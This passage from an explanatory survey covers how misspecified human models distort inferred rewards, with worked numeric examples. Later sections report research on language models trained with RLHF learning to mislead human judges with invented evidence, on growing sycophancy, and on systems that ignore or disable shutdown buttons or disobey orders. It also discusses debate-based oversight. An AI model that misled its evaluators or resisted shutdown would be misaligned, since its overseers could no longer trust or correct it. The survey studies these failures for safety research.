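expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × model error

Here the model error is an average over the situations the person gets into, given her true reward function. The result requires strong log-concavity. This means that if we plot the logarithm of the probability the human model gives to an action against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. So once raising θ has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. A large c means that behaviour distinguishes sharply between different values of θ.

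With unlimited data, the machine chooses the θ at the peak of the curve that plots the model's average log-probability against θ. At the true θ, this average is below the best that any model could achieve by exactly the model error, so it is below the curve's peak by at most that amount. A curve with curvature c drops by at least (c/2) × d² at a distance d from its peak, so (c/2) × d² can't exceed the model error, which gives the bound. Hong and colleagues also impose the curvature condition on the person's real behaviour, but this argument requires it only for the assumed model, which a designer can inspect.

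We can apply the bound to the two reports. Suppose A is really better by 0.65, β is 1, and the designer knows that the gap lies between −1 and 1. Then c is 0.197, the smallest value of P × (1 − P) in that range. If report B's length adds 0.1 to the log-odds of choosing it, the inferred gap is off by 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. If length adds 1.5, the inferred gap is off by 1.5 and the bound is 1.64. The bound is close to the actual error both times, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will write the better report, and with the larger bias the system writes B.

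The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, the value of moving up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, so moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6. When someone moves up, the curve has two peaks, and a small error in the human model can change which is higher. Something similar could happen whenever two goals lie in the same direction.

For a person whose discount factor is γ* when the machine assumes γ̃, they prove that

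model error ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the right-hand side is 13.3, whereas the length bias of 1.5 is a model error of only 0.27. The formula shows that the error vanishes as the two discount factors approach each other, but it is too loose to show how much harm a realistic difference does. A similar formula covers wrong beliefs about the results of actions.

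### Tests with ordinary biases

Hong and colleagues then tested whether ordinary biases do as much harm as the artificial one. In three small grids, a simulated person could head past squares of lava to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. The machine had to infer only the goal's value, from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. It assumed the person was noisily rational, with correct beliefs and patience, but the person either underestimated the chance of going astray or discounted the future too steeply.

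In all three grids, small errors in the human model came with small errors in the inferred reward, and the reward error grew less than proportionally to the model error. The strength of the bias predicted the reward error less well than the model error did. False beliefs about going astray raised the reward error faster in one grid than in the other two, but they also changed the person's behaviour more in that grid.

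The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the machine had to infer the location of the landing pad. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. To test real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls and trained one policy to imitate them all. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The machine's model of the human started out near-optimal, and the researchers mixed in the imitation policy in growing proportions. As the model came closer to the players' behaviour, the inferred location became more accurate, and no small model error led to a terrible estimate.

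This test is easier than practice in two ways. The machine had to find only one number, and the human model improved by incorporating more and more of the right answer. But a real designer corrects one bias at a time. If a rater likes length and dislikes confident prose about equally, the two biases nearly cancel on a report that is both long and confident, so a model that corrects for only one of them may describe her behaviour worse than one that corrects for neither.

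### What counts as close

Suppose the overseer prefers report A to report B by 0.01 and the system infers that she prefers B by 0.01. The error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure, but the system will write the wrong report every time. If she prefers A by 0.1 and the system infers that she prefers it by 5, the error is large, but the system will still write the right report.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* therefore uses a distance that depends on how two reward functions rank policies. The calculation removes differences that can't affect the ranking, scales both functions to the same size, and takes half the remaining distance between them. The result is 0 if the functions rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. For a single choice between two reports, it is 0 if the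 inferred function ranks the right report higher and 1 if it ranks the wrong one higher. A small distance also limits how much true reward the system can lose by optimising the inferred function instead.

One difference that can't affect the ranking is potential shaping. Pick a state, add γx to the reward for every step into it, and subtract x from the reward for every step out of it. The charge comes one step after the bonus, so it counts γ times as much and the two cancel. In general,

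new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

where Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Moving reward between the possible results of one action also leaves the ranking unchanged, as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

When the data are comparisons, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring how badly the learned reward predicts which of two answers people prefer. It argues that if comparisons are the only evidence, there may be no true numerical reward beyond the ordering they reveal. The paper assumes the learned reward is accurate only on typical answers, so a low error doesn't show that it is accurate on the unusual answers a system may find when it optimises.

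### Errors that noisy rationality tolerates

Skalse and Abate call a human model robust to an error if every reward function that fits the person's behaviour under the wrong model is close enough to her true one. This has to hold whatever she values, so a single counterexample shows that the model is not robust. They assume unlimited data, and require that the model could explain any behaviour the person might produce and would lead to a close enough reward function if it were correct.

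By this standard, a model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error. If the designer needs the whole ranking of policies to be right, noisy rationality tolerates only a wrong β, even if the real β varies with what the person values.

If the designer needs only the best policy, the noisy-rationality model can be much less accurate. Skalse and Abate prove that a machine using it will still find the best policy if the person takes every action at least occasionally and, in every situation, takes the best actions most often. Her mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The length bias of 1.5 violates the second condition because it makes the worse report her usual choice.

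### A discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90

Both results about noisy rationality assume that the machine knows the person's discount factor and the effects of her actions. In 2023 Skalse and Abate proved that any error in either removes the guarantee that the machine will find the best policy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows that, for all the standard human models, some reward functions that fit the behaviour can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated function would be, however small the error. Skalse and Abate had presumed that nearly correct values would still give nearly correct results.

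The paper explains the result with an example in symbols, and we add numbers here. A person can walk straight from start to finish, which is worth 0 to her, or go through a middle square. Entering the middle square is worth 0, and moving from it to the finish is worth 1. Her discount factor is 0.90, so the route through the middle is worth 0.90. With β = 1, she takes that route 71% of the time.

The machine assumes a discount factor of 0.91. It can infer from her choices only that (reward for entering) + 0.91 × (reward for leaving) = 0.90, and many pairs of rewards satisfy this equation.

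| Reward for entering | Reward for leaving | Value of the middle route at 0.91 | Value at her real 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| −8.2 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| −90.1 | 100 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The rows differ only by potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.91, so the machine can't tell them apart, however long it watches. If it picks the last row and then plans with her real discount factor, it will send her straight to the finish, although she prefers the middle route. Giving her a choice of exits from the middle square wouldn't help, because potential shaping changes the reward for every exit by the same amount.

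An error about the effects of actions can do similar damage. Suppose the person is on ice, where a step to the right takes her straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function assigns 1 to any movement to the right. Another assigns −1 to moving straight right and 2 to moving diagonally right, which also averages 1. If both assign the opposite values to the matching movements to the left, no behaviour on ice can distinguish them. A machine that assumes the ground is dry, where steps go exactly as intended, could infer either one, even though on dry ground the first rewards a step to the right and the second penalises it.

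This can happen even when the human model is correct. A machine that correctly learns with a discount factor of 0.91 but later plans with 0.90 also has to choose between the rows of the table. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions that fit equally well can then be 1 apart, the maximum distance, even if the new discount factor or environment is very close to the old one.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also throw off the inferred values. A person who slightly prefers report A and one who slightly prefers report B behave almost identically, but they rank the reports in opposite orders. Excluding very small reward functions doesn't solve this, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, with only a tiny part that affects what the person does.

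### Why the two answers differ

The example with the middle square can produce either answer, depending on which rewards are already known. Suppose the designer knows that entering the middle square is worth nothing, and only the reward for leaving is unknown. The machine then infers that reward to be 0.90/0.91 = 0.989 instead of 1. A small error in the discount factor causes an error of about 1% in the reward, as Hong and colleagues would predict.

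If both rewards are unknown, every pair that satisfies the equation fits equally well. The curve then has a level ridge instead of a peak, so c is 0 and the bound of Hong and colleagues doesn't apply. They assume that exactly one reward function fits best, and treat ambiguity as separate from errors in the human model. The table suggests that the two are connected, because the machine's choice of row can change which route it recommends, but only if the discount factor is wrong. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a single best fit fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when to expect strong log-concavity.

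Hong and colleagues also average over the data that one person would typically produce, whereas Skalse and Abate consider the worst reward function that fits. In the table, that worst case requires extreme rewards. At her real discount factor, the middle route is worth 0.90 − 0.01 × (reward for leaving), which is negative only when the reward for leaving is above 90. The smaller the error in the discount factor, the larger the rewards needed to reverse the decision. If the designer knows that no single step is worth more than 10, the error can't change the recommended route.

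*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* allows for prior knowledge about the reward function. If the human model is robust for a restricted set of reward functions, and the machine chooses from that set whenever it can, the guarantee holds with the probability that the person's true reward function is in the set, so the designer has to be right about the set. For example, if only one kind of step has any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm.

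The optimistic result is therefore the better guide when a designer needs to estimate a few well-defined quantities, such as how much a driver minds hard braking. In that case, improving the human model should improve the estimates. They may still not be good enough, since the mistaken models in Chan and colleagues' simulations sometimes left the machine worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour.

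The pessimistic result matters more when a flexible neural network can learn almost any reward function and the system will act somewhere new. Such a system may still work well. For instance, a learner with a bias towards small rewards would reach a harmless solution in the middle-square example, but the designer would be relying on that bias rather than on the person's behaviour. Hong and colleagues partly accept this point. They measure the error in the reward itself rather than in later performance, because some environments can turn a small disagreement between reward functions into a large loss.

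### Options the person never had

A machine can also be wrong about which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020), and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* cites their finding that such errors can sometimes be catastrophic. Under noisy rationality, the severity depends heavily on whether the machine includes options the person didn't have or leaves out ones they did.

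Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseer values accuracy and thoroughness in a report at 1 each. She chooses repeatedly between an accurate report and a thorough one, and picks each half the time. The machine wrongly assumes she could also have chosen a report that was both. With β = 1, someone with her values would pick that report 58% of the time if it were available, but the machine sees that she never picks it. It therefore fits her choices best by inferring that she dislikes both accuracy and thoroughness, and the stronger the inferred dislike, the better the fit. The machine will then write reports that are neither accurate nor thorough, and more data of the same kind will only make it more confident.

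Suppose the machine's model includes the two reports but omits a third she could have chosen that was neither accurate nor thorough. Under Luce's axiom, the machine still correctly infers that she values accuracy and thoroughness equally, but it misses the evidence that she values them at all. If she sometimes picked the omitted report, the machine could discard those choices without distorting the comparison between the other two.

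A designer who isn't sure whether an option was available should therefore usually leave it out, as long as the set of options includes what the person chose. This matters most for demonstrations, where a robot can easily assume that a person could have guided its arm along any path, when some were out of her reach. The advice depends on Luce's axiom, so it can fail when the overlooked option is a near-copy of one of the others.

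### Comparisons that get uneven attention

The theorems about discount factors and dynamics don't carry over directly to raters who compare finished answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies an error that is more likely to affect them, which is that some differences are harder to notice than others. In this model,

log-odds of choosing the better answer = default + attention × gap

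The default covers anything that sways a rater regardless of quality, such as the order of the answers. Attention plays the role of β but can vary from pair to pair. An even vote may therefore mean that two answers are equally good or that the difference is hard to see. An overseer who doesn't check references might choose each of two reports equally often, even if one cites invented sources.

If there is no default, attention that is the same for every pair only rescales the reward, as a wrong β does. Attention that differs between pairs can change the ranking. The example below uses invented values for three reports, with attention levels in the proportions that Xing gives for two of the pairs.

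| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Share who choose the better report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| B over C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |

A is the best report and the majority is right about every pair, but the standard Bradley-Terry fit puts B first. When all pairs come up equally often, the fit ranks reports by Borda count, the sum of their vote shares, which is 1.18 for B and 1.10 for A. B's total is higher because its advantage over C is easy to see. This can happen without extreme rewards or an adversarial person.

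The votes in the table are also inconsistent with Bradley-Terry. Log-odds add under that model, so A should get 77% of the votes against C instead of 55%. Xing found inconsistencies of this sort, larger than chance would explain, in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different language models. Uneven attention could explain them, but so could disagreement among the many voters. A bias that adds a fixed amount for each report's length would not cause such inconsistencies, because the log-odds would still add up and the fit would count the bias as part of the reward.

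Low attention also makes answers less informative. The number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better grows with 1 / (attention² × gap²), so a designer needs about 100 times as many when attention is 0.1 as when it is 1. Helping raters see the difference, for instance by checking the references for them, may be more useful than hiring more raters.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no set of rewards can reproduce the votes exactly, the fitted rewards match the observed vote shares as closely as possible, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. The choice of pairs can therefore change the ranking, as in the earlier Borda count example.

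The inferred rewards can be wrong even when the model fits the data perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues show that if a developer draws the preferred answers from one source and the rejected answers independently from another, Bradley-Terry fits the data exactly. The score it recovers for each answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the first source's probability of producing that answer to the second's. Whether that score reflects the overseer's values depends on why the developer treated one source as better.

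## Checking the human model and acting when it may be wrong

A human model can fit every comparison and still return the wrong values, so a designer needs more than one kind of test before relying on an inferred reward. She can run the inference on simulated people whose values she chose, and look at which questions the model gets wrong. She can also check whether the inferred values explain a different kind of feedback, and compare them with the values other human models infer from the same data. Even together, these tests cannot prove that the values are right, so she must also decide how the system should act while doubt remains.

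### Recovering values the designer already knows

In a recovery test, the designer simulates an overseer with a chosen reward function and set of biases, generates the overseer's choices, and checks whether the inference recovers that reward function. The designer could start with the earlier example, in which report A is better by 0.65 but a length bias of 1.5 leads a fit that assumes noisy rationality to recommend report B. Repeating the test with smaller biases shows that the fit recommends B only when the bias exceeds 0.65. The designer can then measure real raters' length bias by giving them padded reports, and compare it with this threshold.

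The test can also reveal values that the data can't tell apart even when the human model is correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that one action can't make a learner certain of a person's goal if every best action for that goal is also best for another goal. Suppose one possible overseer accepts only report A, while another finds A and B equally good and picks between them at random. If the learner considers both equally likely and sees an overseer who makes no mistakes choose A, it can be only two-thirds sure that she is the first kind. Seeing more choices would tell the two apart here, but not if A were the only best report for both.

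Passing a test with simulated raters shows that the method works for the kinds of people the designer simulated. Real raters may have other biases, or several at once. For example, the planning-budget model of Jacob and colleagues had a large advantage with artificial agents built to match its assumptions, but almost none with human players.

### Checking errors by type of question

Overall accuracy can hide a systematic error. In an invented example, the human model predicts that raters will pick the more accurate of two reports 75% of the time.

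| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar length | 900 | 75% | 78% |
| Less accurate report is much longer | 100 | 75% | 48% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 75% | 75% |

The total matches exactly, but the second row is off by 27 points, about six times the typical chance error with 100 pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) runs a similar check on reward models, comparing how often the models and people prefer answers altered to show a particular fault, such as padding, vagueness or sycophancy (flattering the user or echoing her views). The models' rates differed systematically from people's. This check shows where a reward model departs from its raters, but a model that perfectly matched raters who like padding would still pass.

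The designer can also group errors by the rater's condition, for instance by comparing answers from early and late in a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for biases that arise when a rater's state changes. Asking the same question twice would show how much of the remaining error is random.

A human model can closely fit people's answers to every type of question and still be wrong about their values. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave students ten minutes to judge each of a set of programs written by a language model. The researchers imitated the students' judgements with a rule that approved any program passing the two simplest tests. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the students', almost as high as the students' correlation with one another (0.63). The students' verdicts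 had a correlation of only 0.49 with whether the programs really worked. A designer who chose the target that better fit the students' verdicts would therefore train a system to pass two easy tests.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a more extreme case. A person always chooses a good action over a bad one, but the system records both as the same action. It predicts her perfectly but performs the bad action whenever it acts for her. No accuracy score computed from the system's own records would reveal the mistake.

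### Trying the values on other feedback

If the inferred values are really the overseer's, they should also explain her other kinds of feedback. Suppose her comparisons imply that she values an extra page at 0.3 and a checked reference at 0.1. The designer then gives her a draft and an hour to improve it. If she spends the hour checking references and cutting pages, the sign inferred from her comparisons is wrong for length. A different β for editing could rescale the inferred values but not reverse their signs, so the designer should compare signs and ratios across kinds of feedback, not raw numbers.

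If the check fails, at least one of the two human models is wrong, but the check doesn't identify which. Passing the check is weak evidence that the models are right if the same bias affects both kinds of feedback.

Repeating a judgement under better conditions is more informative. Wen and colleagues gave readers three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with an argument from a language model to help them. Before the model was trained on human approval, the readers were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correct answers were ones that other people had agreed on without a time limit. For questions without an agreed answer, the designer has to assume that slower judgement is better.

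### Listing where rival models disagree

Several human models can pass all these tests, so the designer should fit more than one and compare the decisions they lead to. These three models fit the overseer's ten choices equally well.

| Human model | Inferred values | Report to write | Evidence that would favour this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | B is better by 0.85 | B | She contradicts herself, and padding doesn't sway her |
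| Length bias of 1.5 | A is better by 0.65 | A | She prefers padded copies |
| Two camps sharing a login | Seven people prefer B, three prefer A | B for seven, A for three | Each person is consistent |

The designer doesn't need to resolve every disagreement between the models. If all three imply that the system should correct a false statement, it can do so whichever model is true. She should focus on decisions where the models imply different actions and a mistake would be serious.

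Agreement between the models is reassuring only if they differ in the ways that matter. None of these three allows for an overseer who hasn't noticed that report B's sources are invented, so all three could lead to the same decision, even if she would reject it if she knew.

### Why doubt can make it worthwhile to ask

Suppose the designer rules out the two camps but still thinks random error and length bias are equally likely. Writing B instead of A then gains 0.85 or loses 0.65, depending on which is true, for an average gain of 0.10. The system could write B at once, or it could first show the overseer its plan and let her overrule it.

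Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this choice. A robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Acting is worth U to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot is trying to maximise her utility but is unsure of U. Its incentive to let her decide is

average of [P(she allows it, given U) × U] − the larger of (average U) and 0

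In the report example, writing A takes the place of switching off. The table shows how the average gain depends on how reliably she decides.

| Who decides | Chance of B if it is better by 0.85 | Chance of B if it is worse by 0.65 | Average gain over writing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, without asking | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Overseer who never errs | 100% | 0% | 0.43 |
| Overseer with β = 3 | 93% | 12% | 0.35 |
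| Overseer with β = 1 | 70% | 34% | 0.19 |
| Overseer with β = 0.5 | 60% | 42% | 0.12 |
| Overseer who decides at random | 50% | 50% | 0.05 |

If the overseer never errs, asking her more than quadruples the average gain, because she blocks B exactly when it is worse. The benefit shrinks as she makes more mistakes. When β is below about 0.35, the system does better by writing B without asking.

The table assumes that her errors are random when she reviews the plan. If she does have the length bias, it may affect this decision too, and she would then allow B 70% of the time even when it is worse. At β = 1, she also allows it 70% of the time when it is better, so her decision gives the system no information about which is the case, and asking gains only 0.07. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a shutdown that doesn't depend on U to a lightning strike. The system would gain more by first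 helping her to judge the summaries without being swayed by length, for example by showing her two of equal length with the references checked.

They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution:

incentive = variance × (average slope of P(allow)) − |mean| × P(she overrules its best guess)

The slope measures how much a rise in U increases her chance of allowing the action. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss her interference would cause if it were unrelated to U. If the robot is certain of U, the first term is zero and only the loss remains.

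A system sometimes should not defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers also shouldn't make a system as uncertain as possible, because it would then be less able to pick out useful actions. In their simulations, the system produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty.

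*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the assumptions of normally distributed beliefs and noisy rationality typically unrealistic, and extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. The original game also covers only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

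### When the system is sure of the wrong model

The incentive to ask depends on what the system is unsure about. Suppose its designer allowed only for random error, and the overseer has chosen B in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. The system now estimates the gap in value between the two options at 0.85, give or take about 0.02. It calculates that letting her decide is worth 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.60, while writing B without asking is worth 0.85. If she has a length bias, the system's estimate is still wrong, but the extra data has removed its reason to ask her.

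*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot should follow a person's orders. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does what its estimate of her values recommends. If its human model and prior are correct, the best robot of this kind gets at least as much reward on average as one that always obeys. It gets more than the obedient robot if she makes mistakes, but only by disobeying some of her orders.

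A wrong model can reverse that advantage. In simulations, the person's values were a weighted sum of features of each action, and the robot chose the weights that made the person's orders most probable. A wrong β didn't change this robot's actions. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the right features, and still reached the full advantage after enough orders. But a robot whose model was missing features disobeyed too often, and could earn less than one that always obeyed.

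For example, suppose the overseer can choose between reports of one, two and three pages, and orders the two-page report because it is the most accurate. A system that records only length can give it a positive weight, which makes the longest report best, or a negative weight, which makes the shortest best. Neither weight makes the two-page report best, so the system will treat her order as a mistake.

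Milli and colleagues use this failure to test whether a robot has the right features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether it would have chosen the same action using an estimate of the person's preferences based on that order alone. With the right features, it nearly always should. If the check fails too often, the robot keeps obeying from then on. In simulation, this improved results for robots with missing features and did not worsen them for the others.

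The test detects only values that the robot can't represent. If the features include length, a positive weight on length explains every choice of B, so an overseer with a length bias passes. Always obeying her wouldn't correct the bias either, because the system would repeat it. Adding features also weakens the test, because a model that can explain any order will rarely fail it.

Carey shows that a wrong model can also remove the incentive to accept a shutdown. In Carey's invented game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with even odds, and a safe one is worth 1. In one game out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the system score the −50 as +54. The faulty system then takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because the action seems worth at least 2. The person loses 50 in 5% of games, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, their average result is negative.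 A shutdown button doesn't help if the system is free to ignore it, because the system scores shutting down at 0, which is less than its score for the risky action.

If the programmer forces the system to obey the button, the person can order the safe action and shut down any system that doesn't take it, which gives her an average result of 0.9. This works only while the faulty system can't avoid the button. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the button carries a small penalty, but not if avoiding it brings a small benefit.

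Carey's faulty system assigns zero probability to a sign error. If it had given the correct scoring even a 10% chance, a shutdown order would have made it over 80% sure that continuing would lower the score by 50, because Carey assumes that the person gives wrong orders less than 1% of the time. Carey replies that the designer would have to make the system uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable. The example doesn't show how common such errors are, but it supports Carey's recommendation of a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the learned values.

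### Training against a judge who can be fooled

The tests so far cover only values inferred from existing feedback. But training then changes the answers raters see, and may favour errors they fail to notice.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained small language models on stand-ins for human approval. For each task, they then asked people to judge 250 answers from before and after training. In the table, false approvals are the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct.

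| Task and training signal | Change in approval | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

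The experiment had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models for the question task never received the story the questions were about. The language model got only the beginning, which left out the information needed for the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. It could therefore learn to sound right but not to answer correctly.

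Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason in steps. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. This counts against their statement that the missing text fully explains the original pattern. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

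Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that cutting off long texts is common practice, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check long articles either. This reason fits an overseer who doesn't open the references, but it doesn't justify withholding the story from the model that has to answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training in which neither the answering model nor its judge can find the right answer than about training in general.

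*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is later work that doesn't depend on that experiment. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the training also substantially increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier evidence on sycophancy rarely separated the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, it finds that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and the learned reward, measured before training. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and earn a reward of 1.0, while the rest earn 0.6. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Training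 that multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescales, raises the share that agrees from 50% to about 60%, as the positive covariance predicts. A designer could therefore check a reward model for this problem before using it.

A small number of reliable answers may also prevent the worst outcomes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned from its own judgements of its answers. After long training, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Showing the model the correct answers to 1% of the questions when it acted as judge prevented the collapse. The judge wasn't human, though, and someone has to know the correct answers, which is easier for mathematics than for an overseer's preferences.

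### When people are systematically wrong

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they couldn't assess unaided. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides the points that remain in dispute.

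Evidence that simple versions work may be weaker than it looked. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work that appeared to show that they do. The human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, and that advantage should shrink as models improve.

Debate can cope with random errors by asking more questions, but a systematic error gives the same wrong answer each time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AISI, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, without assuming which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and her opponent, Bob, may replace the human answers to questions of his choice, up to that fraction of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives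 any set of errors of that size. She would usually lose with an argument that rests on a single human answer, but might win with one that has many separate supports.

It is hard to decide which set of questions ε should be measured over. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, all of them about sources they can't look up. A debate over a heavily referenced report might consist almost entirely of such questions, and people would then be wrong on far more than 1% of them. The researchers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people are rarely wrong on those.

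A commenter on the proposal asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One suggestion was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until the method stops being useful, then lower it slightly, but this bases ε on what keeps the method useful rather than on how often people are wrong. The commenter also worried that a small fraction of all questions could include every question relevant to one dispute, which would let Bob defeat a true claim. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments.

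Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that AI systems doing safety research could produce systematic errors that nobody detects, even without sabotage. This could happen on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. According to a post on the same paper, debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose ten reviewers each judge a report correctly 80% of the time, and all ten approve it. Starting from even odds, their approval raises the odds that the report is sound to about a million to 1 if their errors are independent, but only to 4 to 1 if they all make the same mistakes.
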